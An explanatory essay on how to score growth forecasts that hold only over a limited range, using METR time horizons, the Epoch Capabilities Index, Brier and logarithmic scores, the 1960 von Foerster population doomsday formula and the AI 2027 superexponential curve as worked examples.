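# How to score growth forecasts that hold only over a limited range of capabilities

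## Growth curves, capability scales and forecast scores

A growth model is a formula, fitted to data, for how a quantity rises over time or with the inputs that drive it. Demographers use growth models for population and economists use them for output. Since 2025, researchers have also fitted them to measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, hoping to predict when future systems will arrive.

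Many of these models cannot hold everywhere. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any finite limit, and a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date must fail before that date. Either may still forecast well for years. A modeller who knows this will claim only a *range of validity*, meaning the levels, inputs or dates over which the formula should hold. What should count as success within that range? A sensible test requires more than a good fit to past data, because a flexible enough curve can fit almost any past, but it can't require the model to hold for ever, because the modeller has already said it won't. The right test depends on the shape of the curve, the scale on which the forecaster reads it, and the rule for scoring errors.

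### Five growth curves

In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time and the other letters are constants. To make the numbers comparable, every curve starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Curve | Formula | Year 0.5 | Year 1.5 | Year 3 | Where it must break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | At any ceiling; traced back far enough, it also falls below zero |
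| Exponential | y = a·e^(ct) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | At any physical limit, since it passes every finite level |
| Superexponential (one example) | y = e^(a + bt + ct²), with c > 0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 64 | At the same limits, but sooner |
| Hyperbolic | y = b/(t₀ − t) | 1.3 | 4.0 | −2 | Before t₀ (here year 2), when it reaches infinity |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Wherever the quantity passes K, the supposed ceiling |

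Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time never changes. Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before, and hyperbolic growth is the most extreme common type. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes half of the time left before t₀. In the example, the quantity goes from 1 to 2 in a year, from 2 to 4 in six months and from 4 to 8 in three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Past t₀ the formula returns negative numbers, which suggests that it doesn't apply there.

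An exponential curve grows at a speed proportional to its level, and a hyperbolic curve at a speed proportional to the square of its level. A logistic curve (also called a sigmoid, for its S shape) grows at a speed proportional to its level times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. Its speed rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then falls towards zero.

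Halfway through the first year, all five curves lie between 1.3 and 1.5, and a little measurement noise would make them indistinguishable. By year 3 they range from −2 to 64. It is therefore hard to tell from early data where a curve bends or blows up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the research non-profit publishes its measurements of AI systems, gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to them. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the data there can yield very different ceilings.

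The name of a curve also depends on the scale, so a report that a linear trend fitted best is ambiguous unless it gives the scale. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits eight candidate curves to the natural logarithm of METR's measure. A straight line on that scale is an ordinary exponential in the original measure, and the candidate that Epoch lists as exponential is a double exponential, one whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

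### Three scales for AI capability

Benchmark accuracy is the oldest of the common scales. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and accuracy is the share that a system gets right. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, but the usable range is often narrower. Blind guessing on a question with k options succeeds 1/k of the time, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) accounts for this guessing rate in its estimates. Some questions also have a practical ceiling below 100%. For the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, Epoch AI corrects for both limits by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing the result by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

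Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems answer nearly all of it correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* applies the idea to single questions, counting one as saturated when the three most capable reference systems all get it right. Because benchmark scores have a maximum, a growth curve without a ceiling will soon predict impossible scores, however well it describes the underlying progress.

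METR's *time horizon* avoids the fixed ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR gives the same software tasks to people and to AI systems, fits a curve of success probability against task length for each system, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses the stated probability. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can run, and a system usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

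In principle the time horizon has no upper bound, since a task can always be longer, but in practice the longest tasks in the suite limit what can be measured. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had already reported in March that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated; fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original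 suite. These tasks raise the practical limit, but the new part of the scale may not behave like the old one.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no prior reason to expect the approximately linear relation to hold for longer tasks.

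The human times also contain errors. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and it uses estimates for tasks without a reliable human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If someone had forecast when systems would reach a horizon of 40 hours, and METR then corrected an error of that size, the crossing date would move even though no AI system had changed. With a doubling time of four months, it would move by nearly five months. Such errors affect forecasts of the doubling time much less than forecasts of the horizon's level.

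The remaining approach is to merge many benchmarks into an index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, needed such a scale because benchmarks saturated and retired within the period it covers, and no one benchmark had scores for every system. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. It links them through systems that have taken several, much as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula is logistic:

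expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's worked example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

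Suppose capability rises in a straight line at 10 points a year. ARC-AGI scores would make that climb in about 1.3 years and WeirdML scores in about 3.5, both along an S-shaped path. Accuracy would speed up and then level off, even though the capability index rose steadily throughout. A logistic curve fitted to accuracy may therefore forecast accuracy very well and still provide no information about a limit to capability.

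ECI has no maximum, and its unit is arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has a practical bound, however, because Epoch includes a system only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. It therefore needs a steady supply of benchmarks of suitable difficulty for new systems. Epoch AI also warns that a system's value can shift slightly even when its own results have not changed, because each update refits all the data. A forecast on this scale should specify which edition of the index will be used to score it.

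A scale's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the ratio between two growth rates. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index when it investigated AI research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Doubling every score or adding 100 to it would not change that ratio.

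Stretching a capability scale unevenly can change the shape of its growth curve. The forum essay *General capability* argues that benchmark results may be good only for ranking systems, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. In that case, no one can tell whether capability is accelerating, because that requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Epoch AI does present ECI as linear in this sense, so in theory a move from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the logistic formula that Epoch assumed, and a different link between capability and score would space the systems differently. The objection rules out the claim that capability as such grows hyperbolically, but outcomes can still confirm or refute forecasts of a named scale. At ECI's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time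 horizon, so a straight line on the index meant exponential growth in task length. Whether that correspondence lasts also needs to be checked.

### Scores for points and for probabilities

A point forecast is a single number, such as a time horizon of 12 hours on a given date. A probability forecast assigns probabilities across all possible outcomes. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) treats the two separately because they need different measures of error.

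For point forecasts, the usual score is squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. The root mean square error, which Epoch uses for its curves, is the square root of the average squared error over many forecasts. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 4 units adds as much to the total as sixteen misses of 1 unit. The score also depends on the scale. If the forecast is 8 hours, outcomes of 16 hours and 4 hours are equally bad on a logarithmic scale, since each is off by a factor of two, but in plain hours the squared errors are 64 and 16. For a quantity that grows by doublings, the logarithm is usually the better choice, because in plain hours the last few observations outweigh all the others.

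The simplest probability forecast is for a yes-or-no question, such as whether any AI system will have a measured 50% time horizon above 32 hours by a certain date. The Brier score is again squared error, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both.

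| Stated probability of yes | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Unlike the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A growth formula on its own gives one number for each date, which implies that every other outcome is impossible. So the modeller has to say how far from the curve the outcomes are likely to fall before anyone can apply a logarithmic score.

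Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster can never improve the expected score by stating something other than her true belief. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) writes this as an inequality: the expected loss from announcing the true probability is no greater than the loss from announcing any other. If it is always strictly smaller, the rule is strictly proper, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note for both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The Brier case takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is

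q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 90% gives 0.25. Scoring by absolute error would reward her for exaggerating. With the same belief, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

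Strictly proper scoring rules are also useful for judging formulas, even though a formula has no beliefs to misreport. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that such a rule gives the best expected score only to a model whose distribution matches the true one. This guarantee applies only to the expected score. On any single question that resolves yes, a forecaster who said 99% beats one who said 70%, regardless of who had better grounds. This is a particular problem for growth forecasts, because there is only one world population and one frontier of AI capability. Successive measurements of either are far from independent, so ten good scores in a row on one curve may reflect little more than one good guess about its slope.

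### Unseen data and a baseline

In-sample error is a model's error on the data used to fit it, and out-of-sample error is its error on data not used in the fit. The distinction matters most for curves with extra parameters. A quadratic includes the straight line as a special case (when the coefficient of t² is zero), so under least squares it never fits the past data worse than the line, even when the true trend is straight. The bend it adds may be only noise, and extrapolation magnifies that bend.

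The choice of held-out data determines what a test can show. METR's tasks belong to 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian split those families into five groups of roughly equal size, fitted their statistical models to four groups at a time and scored them on the fifth. This tests whether a model predicts success on tasks from families it was not fitted to. It does not test a growth forecast, and the fit does not use the AI systems' release dates. A growth forecast has to be scored on data from after the period used to fit it. Epoch AI scored its curves this way with an expanding-window test, which repeatedly fits each curve to data up to a cut-off date and scores it on later data.

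An error on its own still says little. A miss of 30% over six months may be poor for a slow, regular process and superb for a wild one. Forecasters therefore report *skill*, the improvement over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the growth model did as well as the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse. The natural baseline for a growth model is a simple extrapolation, usually a straight line through the data or their logarithms. Suppose the line predicts 8 hours, the growth model predicts 12, and the outcome is 16. The growth model's skill is 0.83 using squared logarithmic error and 0.75 using squared error in hours. A single observation can produce scores this high, which is a good reason to distrust skill scores based on only a few points.

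The baseline should also be the strongest simple one available. Nguyen and Fithian compared their models with a simpler variant of METR's original method, taken from a METR research note, because the variant beat the original on all but one of their 12 measures. Their models beat the variant on all 12, which is stronger evidence than beating the original would have been. Similarly, showing that a hyperbola beats a straight line through raw time horizons proves little, because hardly anyone would use that line as a forecast.

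### Where a range can end

A modeller can limit a model's range by date, claiming for instance that a formula holds until 2030. The modeller can also limit it by an input, claiming that the formula holds up to some amount of computing power, whenever developers reach that amount. Or the limit can be on the forecast quantity itself, so that the curve holds until the time horizon reaches 128 hours and the modeller makes no claim about longer horizons.

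These bounds coincide only while growth follows the forecast. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a bound at 128 hours and a bound one year away at the same time. If doublings took eight months, the horizon would need two years to reach 128 hours, and during the second year the model would be outside its date bound but inside its level bound. A bound on computing power would fall at a different point, depending on how fast developers add machines. A bound on the level of the forecast quantity is the hardest to score.

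## The 1960 population formula that held for decades and then failed

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published a formula for world population growth in the journal *Science*. Under the formula, the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a Slovenian news report, *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, puts the population at about 8.3 billion.

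The formula eventually failed, but whether it was a good forecast before then depends on what one compares it with.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The derivation starts from the growth rate, which is births minus deaths per person per year. If the rate is constant, population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume the rate falls as a population gets more crowded, because animals compete for food and space. If it falls linearly as population rises, the result is a logistic curve, which had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

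Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people were different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and improving its own living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

The easiest way to solve this is to follow N^(−1/k) instead of N. Under the equation, that quantity falls by the same amount, a/k, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date t₀. When it is zero, N is infinite. Rearranging gives

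N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a)^k

To estimate the three constants, the team collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to 1958, discarding any that seemed merely to copy another, and fitted the curve by least squares. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The version that people usually quote is therefore correct:

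N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is close to 1, the formula is almost a plain hyperbola. Its typical deviation from the data was about 7%. The curve also agrees with the rounded figures in Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), which gives 0.5 billion people in 1650, 1.13 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. The formula gives 0.50, 1.07 and 2.45 billion for those years.

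As a rough test, the paper claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It didn't show the calculations. Even if these figures are right, they measure how far earlier fits would have differed from the 1960 fit. They are evidence that the estimate of t₀ was settling down, but not that anything would happen at t₀.

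### The score against two baselines

The table below compares the formula with two exponential extrapolations from 1960. One uses the average growth rate from 1900 to 1960, about 1.0% a year, when the population grew from roughly 1.65 billion to 3.015 billion. The other uses 1.9% a year, about the average rate of the 1950s. The outcomes are mid-year United Nations estimates from the 2024 revision, so the formula is also evaluated at mid-year (t = 1975.5 and so on). Populations are in billions, with percentage errors in brackets.

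| Year | UN estimate | 1960 formula | Growth at 1.0% | Growth at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.07 | 3.62 (−11%) | 3.51 (−14%) | 4.00 (−2%) |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 (−4%) | 4.08 (−23%) | 5.30 (−0.5%) |
| 2000 | 6.17 | 7.01 (+14%) | 4.51 (−27%) | 6.40 (+4%) |
| 2020 | 7.89 | 28.6 (+263%) | 5.51 (−30%) | 9.33 (+18%) |

The formula is closer to the actual population than the 1.0% baseline in 1975, much closer in 1990 and still closer in 2000. It is less accurate than the 1.9% baseline at every date.

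The formula's skill score, based on squared logarithmic error over 1975, 1990 and 2000, is 0.84 relative to 1.0% growth and about −18 relative to 1.9% growth. Including 2020 lowers the scores to −4.3 and −56.

The choice of 1.9% may benefit from hindsight, but nearby rates give similar results. At 2.0% the exponential still beats the formula at all four dates, and at 1.7% it loses only in 1990, when it is 6% too low. The exponentials also benefit from starting at the measured 1960 population, whereas the formula was already 7% below today's estimate for that year. Scaling the formula's whole curve up to remove this gap changes its errors to −5%, +3%, +22% and +289%, and it still loses to 1.9% growth at all four dates.

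Whether the formula beats a baseline that continues the growth of the 1950s depends on how that growth is continued. An essay of about 1970 in The New York Review of Books projects the growth rate of 1950–60 forward and reaches 7.41 billion in 2000, which is 20% too high and worse than the formula. The essay's projection adds successive billions in 15, 9, 8 and 6 years, which is too fast for a single constant world rate. Holding each region's rate constant could have this effect, because the fastest-growing regions make up a larger share of the world each year. So "the growth rate of the 1950s" doesn't define a baseline precisely enough.

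One popular check makes the formula look more accurate than it was. The check gives 5.99 billion for the start of 1997, about 1% above the UN figure for that year of 5.92 billion. But it rounds the exponent up from 0.99 to 1 without refitting K, which lowers the result by over 3%. The published formula gives 6.20 billion.

### Two errors that cancelled

Comparing levels hides something that growth rates show clearly. These are the average annual rates implied by the UN estimates and by the formula:

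| Period | UN estimates | 1960 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 1975–1990 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 2000–2020 | 1.2% | 7.0% |

The formula's central claim was that population growth would keep speeding up, but growth slowed between the first two periods. Its forecast of population size still became more accurate, because the forecast had started too low and was now rising too fast. It matched the real population at some point between mid-1993 and mid-1994, when it overstated the current growth rate by about a factor of two.

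This also explains why two sources seem to conflict. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that population began to fall behind the formula's path around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The actual and predicted curves crossed at about that time, so a small difference in the population figures is enough to change whether population was ahead or behind.

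### What critics and later checkers found

Some commentators took the paper as a tongue-in-cheek response to fears about population growth, according to IBTimes UK. Others attacked it in earnest, and UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* reports that some researchers called its conclusions nonsensical. IBTimes UK also mentions a more substantial objection, that the model neglected practical limits on how fast a human population can increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues defended the formula in letters to Science in 1961 and 1962.

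Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the later checks of the formula. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in *Science* in July 1975, and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" followed in 1987. Today's estimates support Umpleby's title, putting the population about 12% above the formula in 1975 and about 7% above it in 1987. Being ahead of schedule is still a forecasting error, even if it sounds like a vindication of people who had warned about rapid growth. By 1987 the lead was shrinking only because the formula's growth was accelerating and the population's wasn't.

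Anyone checking the formula in the 1970s also had different population figures from today's. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, written in September 1976, Keyfitz (1977) said the world was then passing 4 billion. The UN now estimates that this happened in late 1974. The formula was about 7% low against 4 billion in September 1976 and about 11% low against today's estimate for that month, so the revision increased its error by about half.

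In a 1990 article, "The Scientific Revolution in Demography", Umpleby described the dispute as one between two scientific traditions. Demographers projected population from fertility and mortality and assumed growth would become stable. Natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate and enlarge their resources, and saw instability in the historical record. Umpleby compared the debate to the scientific revolutions that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described, in which one theory displaces another.

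IBTimes UK and UA.News both report that the formula was more accurate than many or most of the demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s, but the result depends on which forecasts one uses. The New York Review of Books essay quotes projections made in 1963. The medium projection put world population at 4 billion in about 1977, 5 billion in about 1990 and 5.96 billion in 2000, which was roughly 5%, 6% and 3% too low. The formula was 11% too low in 1977 and slightly more accurate than the medium projection in 1990, but by 2000 it was above even the highest 1963 projection, 6.83 billion. This comparison slightly favors the demographers, who had three more years of data.

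*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes an older kind of forecast, in which the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to human populations and predicted one ceiling after another. The population passed each of them. A forecaster in 1960 would have done better with the hyperbola than with a low fixed ceiling, at least for the rest of the century.

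### Why growth stopped accelerating

The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. According to UA.News, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the model matched reality only until demographic trends changed. In the Slovenian report's account of the same interview, he added that nobody knew at the time that the growth rate had peaked.

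The paper had a plausible mechanism, and later writers made it more explicit. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer assumed that the level of technology determines how many people the world can support, and that more people produce more inventors. If population is proportional to technology, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population, then population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, which gives the same hyperbola with k = 1. A standard objection is that the number of inventors per thousand people has never been constant. A few places, such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, produced far more than their share of inventions.

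Even if more people did mean more technology, the argument also requires better technology to lead to more people, and that step stopped working. For most of history, extra food and better medicine allowed more children to survive, and population rose until it used up the gains. In the twentieth century, families in one country after another began to have fewer children as child deaths fell and incomes rose. Technology kept improving, but a growing share of the gains went into higher living standards instead of a larger population. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* attributes the recent slowdown to this spreading decline in fertility, after a long period in which war, poverty and disease had not noticeably slowed global growth. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports.

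Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the same history as a broken loop, in which more people had produced more technology, which had produced more people. He suggests that AI might reconnect the loop by letting money, which can still grow, buy more researchers. This hypothesis is about a quantity other than population, so the population record can't confirm it.

Better parameters would not have fixed the formula. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner proposed a simpler version, N = 200 billion/(2025 − t), which almost exactly matches that year's population. Its forecast was 9% too high by 1990 and 32% too high by 2000, more than twice the error of the 1960 version. Fitting recent data more closely had made the later forecasts worse, because those data included the fastest growth in history. *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) still used an equation in which growth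 depended on the square of the population, two decades after the growth rate peaked.

Other modellers built the slowdown into the curve. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa kept hyperbolic growth for the past but added an inflection point at about 2005, after which the slowdown mirrors the earlier rise. Population no longer becomes infinite in this model, but the date of the inflection point has to be estimated, and the number of people added each year had already started to fall around 1990.

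### Two thousand years of uncertain data

The claim that the formula described two millennia of growth depends on population figures that nobody measured. No census covered most of the world before the nineteenth century. Historians estimate ancient populations from scattered tax records, settlement sizes and assumptions about how many people the land could feed, and they often fill the gaps by assuming smooth growth. A smooth curve may therefore fit these estimates partly because of the assumptions used to produce them. Removing estimates that copy one another, as von Foerster's team did, doesn't solve this if independent scholars made similar assumptions.

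Later estimates fit the formula less well. For the year 0 it gives about 95 million people, while most modern estimates are well above 150 million. It also implies that the population almost doubled over the next thousand years, a period that includes the collapse of the western Roman Empire. *Global population* (2024), which analyses a filtered set of estimates from the end of the last ice age to 2023, finds several breaks in the pattern of growth, one of them at the fall of Rome. Other researchers have found faster growth in the last few millennia BC than in the first centuries AD, the reverse of what a single hyperbola requires. These departures are barely visible on an ordinary graph because the increase since 1800 is so much larger than everything before it.

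So the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from the few centuries before 1960. The doubling times in the Discover figures are enough to show that the acceleration was real, but many curves are compatible with a few centuries of it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well, judging by eye. The published margin of 5.5 years assumed that the equation was right and covered only the uncertainty in its constants.

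### What the authors could have said in 1960

The 1960 paper could have used its own fit and known facts about human reproduction to give a latest possible date for the formula's failure, without predicting the fall in fertility. The implied growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left before t₀, so it is easy to find when the rate becomes absurd. A world in which every country had 50 births and 10 deaths per 1,000 people would grow at 4% a year, and the formula passes that rate in 2002. Even if every woman of child-bearing age, roughly a fifth of the population, had a baby every year and nobody died, growth would be about 20% a year, which the formula passes in late 2021.

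Neither bound would have warned anyone about 1975 or 1990. That would have required a condition tied to the model's mechanism. The model assumed that the growth rate rises with population, so a sustained fall in the rate while population was still rising would have counted against it. Such a fall was visible by the 1980s, when the forecast of population size was still becoming more accurate. The paper could easily have included a condition of this kind.

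The paper recognises that its formula has a limit in the past. Extrapolated backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, far more than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. For the future, it expresses considerable confidence that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, or until about 2020 at the paper's own rate of a hundred generations in two millennia. If the formula was also meant to hold for that long, it failed within its intended range.

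The forecast can be defended as conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the last two millennia, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. The authors also discussed how to prevent the outcome, and calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate. But if every departure from the curve just means the condition didn't hold, the formula can't fail, and its agreement with the population of 1990 can't count in its favour either.

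As a forecast, the formula deserves credit for predicting that population would grow past low ceilings and for staying within 14% of the actual population at the three dates in the table up to 2000. It deserves little credit for its fitted acceleration. The acceleration did help it beat a forecast based on average growth over 1900–1960, because that average combined slow growth early in the century with much faster growth in the 1950s. But a forecaster could have got the same benefit, and smaller errors at all four dates, by assuming that the growth of the 1950s would continue.

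## Stating the range before the result is known

Engineers use Newton's laws of motion, although physicists have known for over a century that the laws are not exactly true. Newton's formula underestimates momentum by 5 parts in a billion at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, and by 13% at half the speed of light. The error is negligible at the speeds that matter in designing a bridge. The case for judging a growth model only inside its range of validity is similar, since a formula can be reliable where people use it and very inaccurate elsewhere.

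Physicists also work with effective theories, which describe what happens up to some energy and make no claim above it. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay turned out to be one. The collision probabilities calculated from it increase with energy and pass 100% at several hundred billion electronvolts, so physicists could tell from the theory alone that it had to fail at or below that energy. It fails at around 80 billion electronvolts, where collisions can create the W boson, a particle the theory leaves out. A growth curve that reaches infinity on some date must likewise fail by that date, but it may fail earlier.

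If a model is scored only within its range, anyone can rescue it after it fails by shrinking that range. The 1960 population formula was never more than 5% wrong from mid-1990 to the start of 1997, so a defender could claim that those years were its range all along. The errors were small only because the formula's curve happened to cross the real one in those years. Most rising curves cross the data somewhere, so a defender who picks the window afterwards can usually find one where the errors are small.

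Physicists did not state the range of speeds over which Newtonian mechanics is accurate until after Einstein's work of 1905. They could set the range afterwards because relativity gives the size of Newton's error at every speed, including speeds that nobody had tested, and later experiments could have contradicted it. A growth modeller can likewise revise a range after a miss, but the miss stays on the record and the modeller earns credit for the new range only on data that arrive later.

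### What a scoreable claim needs

Suppose a forecaster says that the 80% time horizon will follow an accelerating curve over a limited range. For the forecast to be scoreable, she has to set the boundary of that range in advance, in terms that others can check without knowing how the forecast turned out. She could say, for example, that the curve will hold until the horizon reaches 128 hours. Saying that it will hold "until the trend breaks" doesn't work, because the only sign of a broken trend is that the forecast was wrong.

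The forecaster should also give a reason for the boundary. Without one, she could stop the curve just short of wherever she expects trouble, and a run of successes would show only that she had chosen easy questions. A reason also helps others see when the range has ended early. If she expects the curve to hold as far as 128 hours because companies can keep adding computing power at the present rate until then, a collapse in investment might end the range at 40 hours. She has to name that condition beforehand, or she could use it later to excuse a failed forecast.

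She also needs a rule for forecasting beyond the boundary. If her curve reaches 128 hours in a year, someone may reasonably ask how likely the horizon is to exceed 200 hours in 18 months. If she declines to answer, her record will leave out the questions she found hardest. The rule can be crude, such as returning to a simple extrapolation or giving a very wide spread of probabilities. It also has to cover slow growth, where her curve has passed the boundary but the measured horizon is still 60 hours.

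### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI progress in which a company automates coding by March 2027. In a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the modelling behind that date. They forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them, with 5% of its computing budget.

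Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods, the simpler of which extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth from there, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to a slowing trend; Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

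They stated this rule in words. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into a formula. Call the starting horizon H₀, the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α, here 0.1. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

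t = T₀·[1 − (1 − α)^n]/α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T₀, so the number of doublings after time t is

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀)/ln(1 − α)

The horizon is H₀ multiplied by 2^n, which gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With the published numbers, the horizon t months after March 2025 is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/α = 45 months, in December 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite.

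The curve belongs to the same hyperbolic family as the 1960 population formula, but each doubling uses up a tenth of the time left before infinity instead of about half. The approach is gentler, and for the first year the curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential:

| Months after March 2025 | Doublings, each 10% faster | Doublings, constant 4.5 months | 80% horizon, each 10% faster | 80% horizon, constant |
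|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 12 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 18 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |

After 12 months the accelerating curve is ahead by a factor of 1.2, about the size of the error in recent 50% horizons that METR corrected in March 2026. After 24 months it is ahead by a factor of 3.7, which would be hard to explain by an error of that size.

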